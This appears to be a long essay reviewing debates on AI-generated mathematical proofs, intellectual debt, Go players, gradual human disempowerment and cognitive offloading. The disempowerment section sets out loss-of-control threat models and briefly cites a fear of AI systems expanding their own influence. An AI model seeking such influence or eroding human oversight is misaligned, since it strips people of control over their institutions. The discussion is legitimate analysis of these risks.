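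Famous problems had resisted every known method, so anyone who solved one almost certainly had a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof, sometimes for many years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. As long as people did all the solving, the number of solved problems was a fair guide to how much they had learned. If AI solves a problem, that number goes up even if nobody has learned anything, much as the Turkish pupils' practice marks rose without any gain in the exam.

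The medallists fear that solutions will come too fast for people to absorb. Companies often announce them in a rush, without a proper write-up that identifies the new methods and credits earlier work. An idea survives in mathematics because people develop it and teach it to others, and the medallists warn that this process could break down. Supervisors also choose problems to build their students' skills, so a problem can be worth a student's time even if nobody badly needs the answer.

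"A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" asks mathematicians, AI companies and society to address these issues urgently, but proposes no pause, rule or limit on what companies may release. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September, according to M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

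Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but finds the declaration unsatisfying, because universities have always rewarded output. Departments count papers, and journals compete for results. Doğan writes that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This is a fair criticism of the medallists' silence about their own profession, but it doesn't weaken their main point, because a bad measure does more damage once a machine can maximise it.

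Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, raises a different objection in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). He agrees that people learn from attempting a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by studying the differences between successive cubes. He failed, but such sequences made much more sense to him when he later studied them at school. He disagrees with the letter about mathematicians' aims. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to call either attitude wrong.

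That is a reasonable defence of mathematicians who mainly want answers, but it gives them little reason to expect understanding to survive. If understanding is a means to solutions, they have less reason to pursue it when AI provides the solutions without it.

### Credit for proofs by AI

Three months earlier, another group of mathematicians and scholars had raised similar worries in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. They say that a proof makes a conclusion certain and also shows why it is true. A proof that a computer has checked does the first even if nobody has read it.

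Alper and colleagues also worry that researchers may start choosing questions because AI can handle them, when experts would consider other questions more important. That would be a loss of control over what mathematicians study, even if every mathematician kept their skills. Alper and colleagues make more specific recommendations than the Fields medallists. They recommend that authors disclose the tools they use and take responsibility for the results, and suggest that mathematical organisations might require people to describe the central arguments of proofs found by AI.

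The Leiden Declaration reserves credit for humans, but AI companies don't always accept this. In May 2026, the paper on OpenAI's solution to the Erdős unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, listed only "OpenAI" as its author. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI considered the solution an achievement of the whole company and thought it wrong to single out the people who had prompted the AI and checked the proof. Most publishers refuse to list AI tools as authors because a tool can't take responsibility for a paper.

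If Lean has checked the proof, readers hardly need anyone to vouch for it, but they may still want someone to explain it. Authors have traditionally done both. Readers can't tell from a company's name whom to ask, or whether anyone there could answer.

The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. The analysis also found that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. By late November, about half of new papers acknowledged AI use, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

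For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 papers posted in two fields during one week in September. In 53 of them (34.9%), the authors said they had used AI for the mathematics. Another 85 (55.9%) had no statement about AI, and only six had a statement that the authors had used none. De Bie thinks the 34.9% probably understates real use. The share has risen over the year, but this may be partly because more authors now disclose their AI use, since people like De Bie have been writing to ask them for such statements. An author who used AI may also understand the proof, so these figures measure how widely AI is used and don't show how much understanding has been lost.

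### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, uses the term *intellectual debt* for what people take on when they use an answer before they know why it works. Zittrain's main example is medicine, where companies often discover drugs by trying substances on mice, and patients may take a drug for decades before anyone can explain it. Aspirin dates from 1897, but nobody explained how it works until 1995. Zittrain worries about a society that takes on many such debts at once without keeping track of them, but doesn't suggest that patients should have refused aspirin before 1995.

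Without an explanation, nobody can predict when an answer will stop working. The danger grows when unexplained answers interact. Ten drugs form 45 possible pairs, but 100 drugs form 4,950, far too many to test. Even rules that people understand can combine badly. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a book about flies on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. One seller set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a round. Zittrain expects AI systems that use each other's output to be much harder to predict.

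A mathematical proof fits this description only in part. For most of the twentieth century, there was no explanation of how aspirin works, but a proof contains all the reasons its theorem is true. A theorem also can't fail in an unusual case, because the proof covers every case the theorem applies to. And doubts don't accumulate when one result depends on another. A mathematician could base a new theorem on 99 proofs that nobody has understood, and if Lean had checked them all, the theorem would be as certain as any other.

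A person can have all the reasons for a result without understanding them. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 on a difficult manuscript, until every step seemed right. When the supervisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing". The understanding came years later, when Fortnow and a colleague wrote a different proof of the same result.

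Intuition of this sort helps people see what follows from a result and what doesn't. Computer scientists can translate many hard problems into 3-SAT, including the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Someone who knew only that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false might expect a faster way to find such routes. Computational Complexity explains that the new method doesn't provide one, because the translation adds so many variables that the gain in speed is lost.

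An AI could have explained that too. If it can always do so, people will need less understanding to make progress, and the debt will keep them from few theorems. But they will still have to decide which questions are worth asking, and someone who doesn't know why any of the existing results hold can hardly judge that without asking the AI again. So in mathematics, the amount people would have to learn before they could judge for themselves compounds. To understand the theorem that rests on 99 unread proofs, a mathematician might have to work through many of them.

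Zittrain recommends keeping a record, something like a balance sheet, of where people have relied on answers they can't explain. Mathematicians already do this for statements they can't prove. Researchers who relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis began their theorems with "if ETH is true", so when it fell, others could see which results had lost their support. Many of those results may still be true. Authors could similarly note which of the theorems they use have no proof that anyone can explain.

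### Mathematicians already use theorems they don't understand

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who wrote the other of Proofs and Prompts' two replies, considers this normal because mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. For example, the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, has a proof thousands of pages long, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen sees formally checked AI proofs as an addition to the mathematician's tools, and points out that nobody misses the old ways of finding longitude now that satellites do it.

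Fortnow's experience supports the first part of this. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs, even after hearing their authors lecture on them, and decided to trust the authors and anyone else who had read the papers. Those authors knew how their proofs worked and could answer questions, but with a new proof by AI, there may be no such person. The comparison with longitude also works only if people want just the answer. That is true of a ship's captain, but much less true of someone reading a proof about 3-SAT that will never solve a practical problem.

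How much this matters depends on how fast people catch up, and they caught up quickly with the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI announced it on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to Computational Complexity, by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that gave up some of the method's speed for a simpler argument, and Bernardo Subercaseaux had noticed a new consequence for a standard mathematical model of computers. In November, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Siggy, 2026), a blog post by a writer with a doctorate in physics, gave a rough outline of the argument.

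This is good evidence that people can understand an AI proof soon after it appears, but this proof was bound to attract attention. Researchers had worked with the hypothesis for 27 years, and OpenAI arranged for three leading specialists, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, to verify and study the proof. Specialists will study few of the other manuscripts this closely.

OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, reports that mathematicians have set up a shared online collection where specialists can annotate and rewrite OpenAI's October papers. A $15 million programme at the Simons Foundation will also help mathematicians adapt. Anthropic and OpenAI are paying for part of the programme, which gives them a say in an effort to set standards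 for their own tools.

Students at the California Institute of Technology changed their plans in a similar way. They had organised a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to attack open problems, and several thousand people signed a letter against it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the organisers and their critics agreed that teams would instead look for new proofs of old results, such as one whose existing proof fills more than 250 pages of a 1963 journal. Teams would have 40 hours for the problems, and some would then spend two months revising their work with mentors. OpenAI dropped its sponsorship just as the organisers and critics were starting to talk, and soon afterwards Anthropic and the organisers agreed to end Anthropic's involvement.

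Formal checking can also teach people something, because it exposes gaps in human arguments. In 2023, Terence Tao, one of the 25 medallists, found a small error in one of his own papers while formalising it in Lean: a formula in the proof broke down for certain small numbers. The proof in *Complexity and Lean* needs a separate argument for very short inputs, which mathematicians usually skip on paper. Neither problem threatened the main result, so these examples show more about the care that Lean requires than about deeper understanding.

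### What happened to Go players

Go provides a longer record of what happens to experts after AI overtakes them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better decision.

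Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Professionals can't consult a program during a serious game, so the study measured what they could do alone. Its results are evidence against the idea that people stop improving once a machine surpasses them.

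Go is weaker evidence about understanding. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that professionals' moves improved most early in the game, and a player can memorise a good opening without knowing why it works. Go players also kept a strong reason to practise, because a person still has to win every new game, however good the programs become. But in mathematics, once AI has solved an open problem, nobody else can be the first to solve it.

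### Signs that understanding is growing or shrinking

Nobody has measured whether mathematicians as a group understand more or less than they did before these results. In the essay *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. That is a sensible guide to what to look for, and by that standard, having fewer problems left for humans would not in itself be bad news.

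Hiring could provide one test of whether authors understand their own papers. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by theoretical computer scientists who want departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to check more thoroughly that the candidate understands them. The candidate might give a *chalk talk*, explaining the work at a blackboard. If departments recorded how well candidates did each year, they would see whether authors' understanding was improving or declining, although the records would not cover proofs that no candidate had worked on.

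For those, researchers could return to OpenAI's 372 problems in a few years and see how many of the proofs someone can explain without AI. They could also count how often people had adapted a proof's method to a new problem, which takes more understanding than citing the theorem. If mathematicians often cited the theorems but rarely reused the methods, that would suggest their understanding was lagging behind their use of the results. Counting papers wouldn't help, and even counting simplified proofs could mislead, because AI can write both.

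A more direct test would be to ask specialists to predict whether a method will extend to a neighbouring problem, and then have AI find out. People who understand the method should predict better than people who have read only the theorem. Researchers would need to start soon to get a baseline for later results. Casner and colleagues had no record of how well their pilots could navigate 20 years earlier, but most mathematicians who learned to solve problems without AI are still working and could take such a test now.

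## Gradual disempowerment: a society that no longer needs human work

OpenAI needed mathematicians to check and explain its proofs, as airlines need pilots and hospitals need doctors. Being needed gives people some influence, because they can refuse, strike or leave. *Gradual disempowerment* is a scenario in which people across a society lose that influence because AI does most of the work that companies and governments once needed people for. It has not happened, and researchers can't run a trial of it. The argument that it could happen is based on incentives, with some support from history.

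*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It describes passive loss of control across a whole society, which can happen without any AI system seeking power. People lose influence because companies, officials and individuals all have good reasons to use AI in place of a person.

### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call a system *aligned* to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as to AI. They make six claims:

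1. Economies, governments and other large systems mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
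4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas help supply a customer's coffee because they want the money. The customer has money mainly because someone else pays for the customer's work. None of these people has to care about the others. Household spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for work about 60%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. AI could take over the farming, driving and serving, but most customers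 would then lose the income that makes it worth selling them coffee.

Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, run public services, and follow orders as soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wants productive workers and a willing army has reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to avoid antagonising the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated security force would remove both limits.

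The limit on culture is cruder, in that an ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such an ideology going with few human believers. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring it out in models from other companies. But Sydney has done little harm, and it spread because people found it interesting, so it is weak evidence that ideas can thrive without human interest.

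Voting and shopping may not make up for the loss of this pressure. Voters choose a government only every few years and then rely on officials to carry out its promises, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money to spend. Workers can bargain at any time, as long as their employer needs them. It is hard to say how much of people's influence comes from being needed because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

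### A government that lives on AI profits

If a government collects €100 billion a year in taxes, €80 billion from wages and €20 billion from company profits, a year-long strike by a tenth of the workforce costs it €8 billion. Better schools that raise wages by 5% bring in another €4 billion. Ministers therefore have a financial reason to keep workers content and well educated, even if they think little of them.

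Thirty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now collects €200 billion a year in tax, €195 billion from the profits of AI companies and €5 billion from wages. A year-long strike by a tenth of the remaining workers would cost it €0.5 billion, or 0.25% of its revenue. Improving schools enough to raise wages by 5% would bring in another €0.25 billion, while building enough power stations to raise AI profits by 5% would bring in another €9.75 billion. Most citizens live on a monthly payment from the state.

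Everyone can still vote, and life may well be more comfortable than before. But ministers who want to cut the payment or postpone an election have less to fear. The AI companies supply nearly all the government's revenue, so they usually get the lighter rules they ask for. They also spend money to sway public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. People increasingly get their news and advice from these companies' assistants, and see less wrong with handing more work to AI. They elect politicians who allow it, and the companies' profits rise again.

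Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. The monthly payment replaces lost wages, but it gives the state power over people whose taxes used to fund it. If citizens respond by demanding more direct control over the state, its decisions will depend more on their beliefs, which AI increasingly shapes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden" and cite it in reply to people who expect redistribution to solve the problem.

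*Position* (2026), which argues for a "token tax" on AI, treats the same scenario as a reason to pass the tax soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for what people need, but a government that relied on it for revenue would be in much the same position as the one in the example and could ignore its citizens just as easily.

Both papers compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. It can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. *Position* says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but that isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where citizens have little say in government but oil money has paid for a fairly comfortable life.

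Norway also earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its workers heavily, so it doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing their money. Rentier states make it plausible that a government with its own income can avoid becoming democratic, but they are weaker evidence that an established democracy would stop being one.

### Less influence, or too little to live on

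Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the problem. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay as rich or get richer, but their share of influence over what happens shrinks. Suppose households spend €70 of every €100 in an economy. If the economy grows twentyfold while household spending only doubles, households will be twice as rich but account for just 7% of spending. Parliament might still pass laws, but AI systems would draft and interpret them.

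For culture, the paper draws a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways their art and traditions are flourishing more than ever, helped by modern technology, but these peoples have little influence over the states they live in.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get necessities even though the economy is enormous. AI businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing hard to afford even when entertainment is almost free. Laws might become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand or influence.

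The step from the first kind to the second is the largest in the argument. Households with 7% of a vast economy can easily buy food unless land and energy prices rise much faster than their income, which would happen only if a government allowed it. Even so, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher the paper cites, personally estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. The evidence so far doesn't support a figure that high.

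### Why people might delegate more than they want

Competition could push people into this even if almost everyone would prefer to avoid it. Suppose two insurers are each deciding whether to let AI run the business. The numbers below are how highly the owners of one insurer rate each outcome, counting both profit and their ability to understand and direct the company.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival hands over to AI |
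|---|---|---|
| Keep people in charge | 10 | 4 |
| Hand over to AI | 14 | 8 |

The owners do better by handing over whether the rival keeps people in charge (14 instead of 10) or hands over too (8 instead of 4). The rival's owners face the same choice, so both companies hand over and get 8 each, although they would have got 10 each if both had kept people in charge. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

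Kulveit and colleagues expect many companies to face such a choice, because firms that insist on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive. Employers also pay payroll taxes and must follow wage and safety rules that don't apply to software. Even the expectation of automation can speed it up, by causing never-skilling before AI has taken over the work. A student who thinks AI will soon do all translation has little reason to learn the job, and a few years later, agencies that can't find translators have to use AI.

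A law that bound both insurers would solve their dilemma, but no government can bind rival countries. If some countries give up part of AI's economic benefits to keep people in charge, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who concluded in a 2024 study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

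*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the overall process as a build-up of delegations that are often rational individually. Humanity has no central authority that could assess their combined effect and decide to stop delegating. Humanity has survived past mistakes partly because countries and institutions tended to fail in different ways, but their failures would be more alike if they all relied on a few AI models. People may first face competitive pressure from other people working with AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such teams could outcompete others on efficiency even if their members are situationally disempowered and their work no longer reflects human values.

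Competition is likely to put the most pressure on people to give up human oversight where the savings are large and no regulator covers all the competitors, as between countries in an arms race. If oversight cost the insurers very little, their owners would have little reason to give it up. The New Zealand accident insurer is a public body, so it did not have to worry about a rival undercutting it when it decided that its software would never reject a claim. Airlines compete fiercely on price, but they all put two pilots in the cockpit because regulators require it.

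### Earlier versions of the idea

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. When it starts to fail, nobody understands it well enough to repair it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called a similar danger *enfeeblement*. If machines run civilisation, people have less reason to learn how to run it, and knowledge passed down through generations could be lost.

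Forster and Russell worried about people losing abilities. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could be as capable as ever and still lose influence, because nobody would need what they can do.

Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) comes closer. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that machine learning would make people much better at getting "what we can measure", such as fewer reported crimes instead of safer streets. This resembles the fourth of the six claims. He also feared that AI systems would learn to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown, which gradual disempowerment doesn't require.

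### Would people notice and resist?

People might not notice relative disempowerment until late, because it could look like success: the economy would be growing, and crime might be falling. Wages could also mislead people. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios nevertheless treat people as far too passive. Jedlička examines the work of Kulveit's group and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe many feedback loops, but in Jedlička's reading all of them make matters worse. In real societies, people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which can slow or redirect a technology.

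Workers have often resisted machines that threatened their jobs. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones. They could also face powerful opponents, since many people will have jobs or investments that depend on AI.

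Countries will probably diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of regulation and social security, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment is unlikely, and that some countries may reverse course. Public reaction could also change how AI develops before the most advanced systems exist, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*.

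This is a good criticism of how smoothly the scenario unfolds. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt mainly as something an automated security force could predict and prevent. But they think people can still intervene, and suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, speeding up democratic processes, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, though, and admit that nobody has a convincing plan.

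Conflict doesn't guarantee that people regain control either. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička accepts that the effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on AI while the studios still needed writers. If that helped them win, resistance is most likely to work early, while employers and governments still depend on the people resisting. If countries diverged, one that kept people in charge and prospered would give others a model to copy, but one that fell behind would be under pressure to give up human control.

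Jedlička concedes that some paths may still end in the disempowerment these scenarios describe, and that a society could follow one for a long time before a sudden revolt. The critique gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or worldwide, but doesn't show that it can't happen.

### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

Some AI safety researchers object that if AI systems obey their owners, those owners will stay in charge. Shareholders could tell their AI to protect their interests and ask it whether they were about to lose control. If it honestly warned them that they were, they would change course. On this view, the real danger is that a few people gain enormous power or that AI systems don't obey, and both differ from humanity gradually losing its influence.

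One of the six researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* has replied that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of it either. That is true, but companies still generally make money for their shareholders, who can spend it however they like, so owners don't lose control of the profits just because they don't know the details.

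A better reply is that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, these representatives might not be able to stop an arms race or a race to automate, because each would be loyal to a different person. Another of the six researchers gives the analogy of monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human advocates, but the advocates can't always take part in the city's economy as freely as other people. They become a small and weak constituency, and the monkeys eventually have to sell the forest. The researcher is not certain this would happen, and says much depends on whether such collective problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

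The critics answer that an AI can stay loyal to its owner without being much less competitive. An owner could tell an AI to compete as hard as any rival and let the owner decide only how the profits are ultimately used. In the insurers' dilemma, that would be a third option, worth nearly as much as handing over control completely. It works only if the AI stays loyal through years of rapid change and the owner can tell whether it has.

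Owning property hasn't always protected people from losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and lost much of their power to entrepreneurs. However, that power went to other people, and many aristocrats stayed rich.

The objection is therefore fairly strong against the claim that all of humanity would lose control, at least if AI systems reliably obey. It is much less reassuring for people who own little. They would lose their bargaining power whether it went to AI systems or to a thousand shareholders, and would have to rely on their votes.

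### Can people keep political power without economic weight?

The example of pensioners suggests that votes can be enough to give people political power when their work isn't needed. Most pensioners no longer work and can't usefully strike, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, but politicians in democracies are wary of cutting pensions because pensioners vote. Doing necessary work doesn't guarantee political power either. Whole economies depended on the work of enslaved people and colonial subjects, whose rulers denied them the vote for generations.

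But pensioners live in countries where other people work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Those workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have their own reasons to defend pensions. No country has yet consisted almost entirely of people its government could safely ignore. The example shows that one group can keep its political power after losing its economic weight, but not that everyone could do so at once.

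Disempowerment would be permanent only if people also lost every realistic way of reversing it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't show that this has happened. People may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. In the country that lives on AI profits, voters might still elect a party that breaks up the AI companies, and officials might switch to another supplier or hire people again.

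Each of these remedies could fail for a different reason. Voters might be afraid of losing their monthly payment, all the suppliers might want the same terms, and the ministries might no longer employ anyone who knows the work, as the Finnish company found with its fixed assets. Anyone arguing that disempowerment would be permanent would have to show why all the remedies would fail together and keep failing. Kulveit and colleagues explain why the failures might be linked, but they don't show how likely that is.

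### How fast could it happen?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. They see AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But even if AI finds a promising drug in a week, for example, clinical trials still take years.

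They also see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where a computer can check the answer, at which AI has improved rapidly. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents had written. As long as that gap lasts, employers will need people for the open-ended work. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, similarly argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs will change radically.

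If they are right, societies have more time to notice and respond, and human work will be needed for longer. This is a strong reason to doubt that disempowerment is only a few years away, but a weaker reason to doubt the scenario altogether. Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process that needs no sudden leap in ability, and it could still happen if a government took 40 years to replace its officials with AI.

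Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every bottleneck. They ask how regulators could make drug testing faster, which would benefit patients. But many delays exist because a person, such as a judge, safety inspector or local councillor, has to understand something and agree to it. Removing that person to end the wait would also remove some human influence. Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as an important source of stability and want to reform them, so they would probably want to end the wait without losing that influence, though whether this is possible will vary by bottleneck.

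### Which trends would count as evidence?

The most familiar measure is the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60% in the United States for over a century, so it gives no sign that the scenario has begun. Official US figures for businesses outside farming do show a fall of several percentage points since 2000, but most of it came before 2015, so today's AI can't have caused it.

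Even a steep new fall would be ambiguous, because the money might go to human shareholders, including workers' pension funds. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. That would be difficult, because company accounts record whatever a company's AI earns as the company's profit. The researchers also suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI.

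Tax revenue would be a more direct test of the example above, in which wages eventually supply only 2.5% of the government's income. Across the rich countries in the OECD, personal income tax and social security contributions raised about half of all tax revenue in the early 2020s, and taxes on company profits raised a little over a tenth. Governments that depend this heavily on earnings still have strong financial reasons to care whether people have jobs.

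The evidence on government decisions is patchier. New Zealand's public insurer lets software approve claims but leaves every refusal to people. Some governments publish lists of the AI systems their agencies use, but the lists don't include how many decisions each system makes or how often an official changes one, which are the figures needed to detect a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring how complex laws have become, but complexity is weak evidence of AI's influence, because lawyers were writing laws that few citizens could understand long before AI.

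None of these measures yet shows that AI has reduced citizens' influence over a government. This is only mildly reassuring, because AI still does little of what governments need people for, and the argument is about what happens when it does nearly all of it. For now, researchers could learn more from countries whose oil revenue has risen or fallen sharply, by checking whether governments were more responsive when they depended more on their citizens' taxes. Political scientists have disagreed about this for decades, partly because countries with oil differ from others in many ways.

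Attempts to take work back from AI would also show how hard that is. If a parliament voted to return benefit decisions to caseworkers, outsiders could see whether the agency still had people who knew how to make them, how long the change took, and whether the government gave up because of the cost.

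## When dependence is a harm and when it is not

Dependence can't be a harm in itself. People rarely campaign to get back work that a reliable tool has taken over. Engineers don't miss the slide rule, and few drivers want to go back to reading a map at the wheel. Many of them depend on the newer tool, but most are better off with it.

### Calculators, maps and writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that people who trust writing will stop using their own memory. He may have been right about memory, but writing also let people keep records and follow arguments too long to memorise, and hardly anyone thinks literacy made people less intelligent overall.

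Calculators have a similarly good record. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. The exception, in the older review from 1986, was that sustained use seemed to harm the basic skills of average nine- and ten-year-olds. Most pupils in that review were also learning to calculate on paper, so it shows that calculators need not undermine arithmetic lessons, but it doesn't show that calculators can replace those lessons.

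Satellite navigation may do more damage. In a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, habitual users had worse spatial memory, and it declined more steeply over three years. Only 13 people took part in the follow-up, though, and even a real decline may not matter much to a driver. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* points out that if directions are always available and rarely wrong, people arrive whether the directions come from their brain or their phone.

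The largest body of evidence is also reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Some of this association may be reverse causation, because people whose memory is failing may stop using computers.

Generative AI could still differ from earlier tools. A calculator takes over arithmetic and a search engine takes over some remembering, while a driver with satellite navigation still decides where to go. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* observes that generative AI can also take over reasoning and evaluation. Margondai and colleagues consider this a good reason why AI might break the historical pattern, but they call the idea a hypothesis with limited support so far.

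### A notebook as part of the mind

Some philosophers doubt that a person who relies on a good tool has lost anything. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

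Clark and Chalmers argue in "The Extended Mind" that if something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the person's thinking. They give a real example from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, so the button does some of their thinking for them.

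Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, finds things in it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, although Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this is necessary. The notebook qualifies even though Otto can't read it in the shower, because Inga's memory has short gaps too, such as when she is asleep.

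If they are right, a test of unassisted performance can mislead. Taking away Otto's notebook to find out how good his memory really is would be like removing part of Inga's brain to test hers. Both would do worse, but that wouldn't show that either had been thinking badly before.

In 2025 Clark applied the idea to generative AI. Transformer quotes him as writing that "the brain is unconcerned about where and how things get done", and that people are strangely resistant to recognising their own hybrid nature. But according to *Doom Researching* (2026), a paper on compulsive information-seeking with AI, he also recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that stop delegated thinking from degrading people's own.

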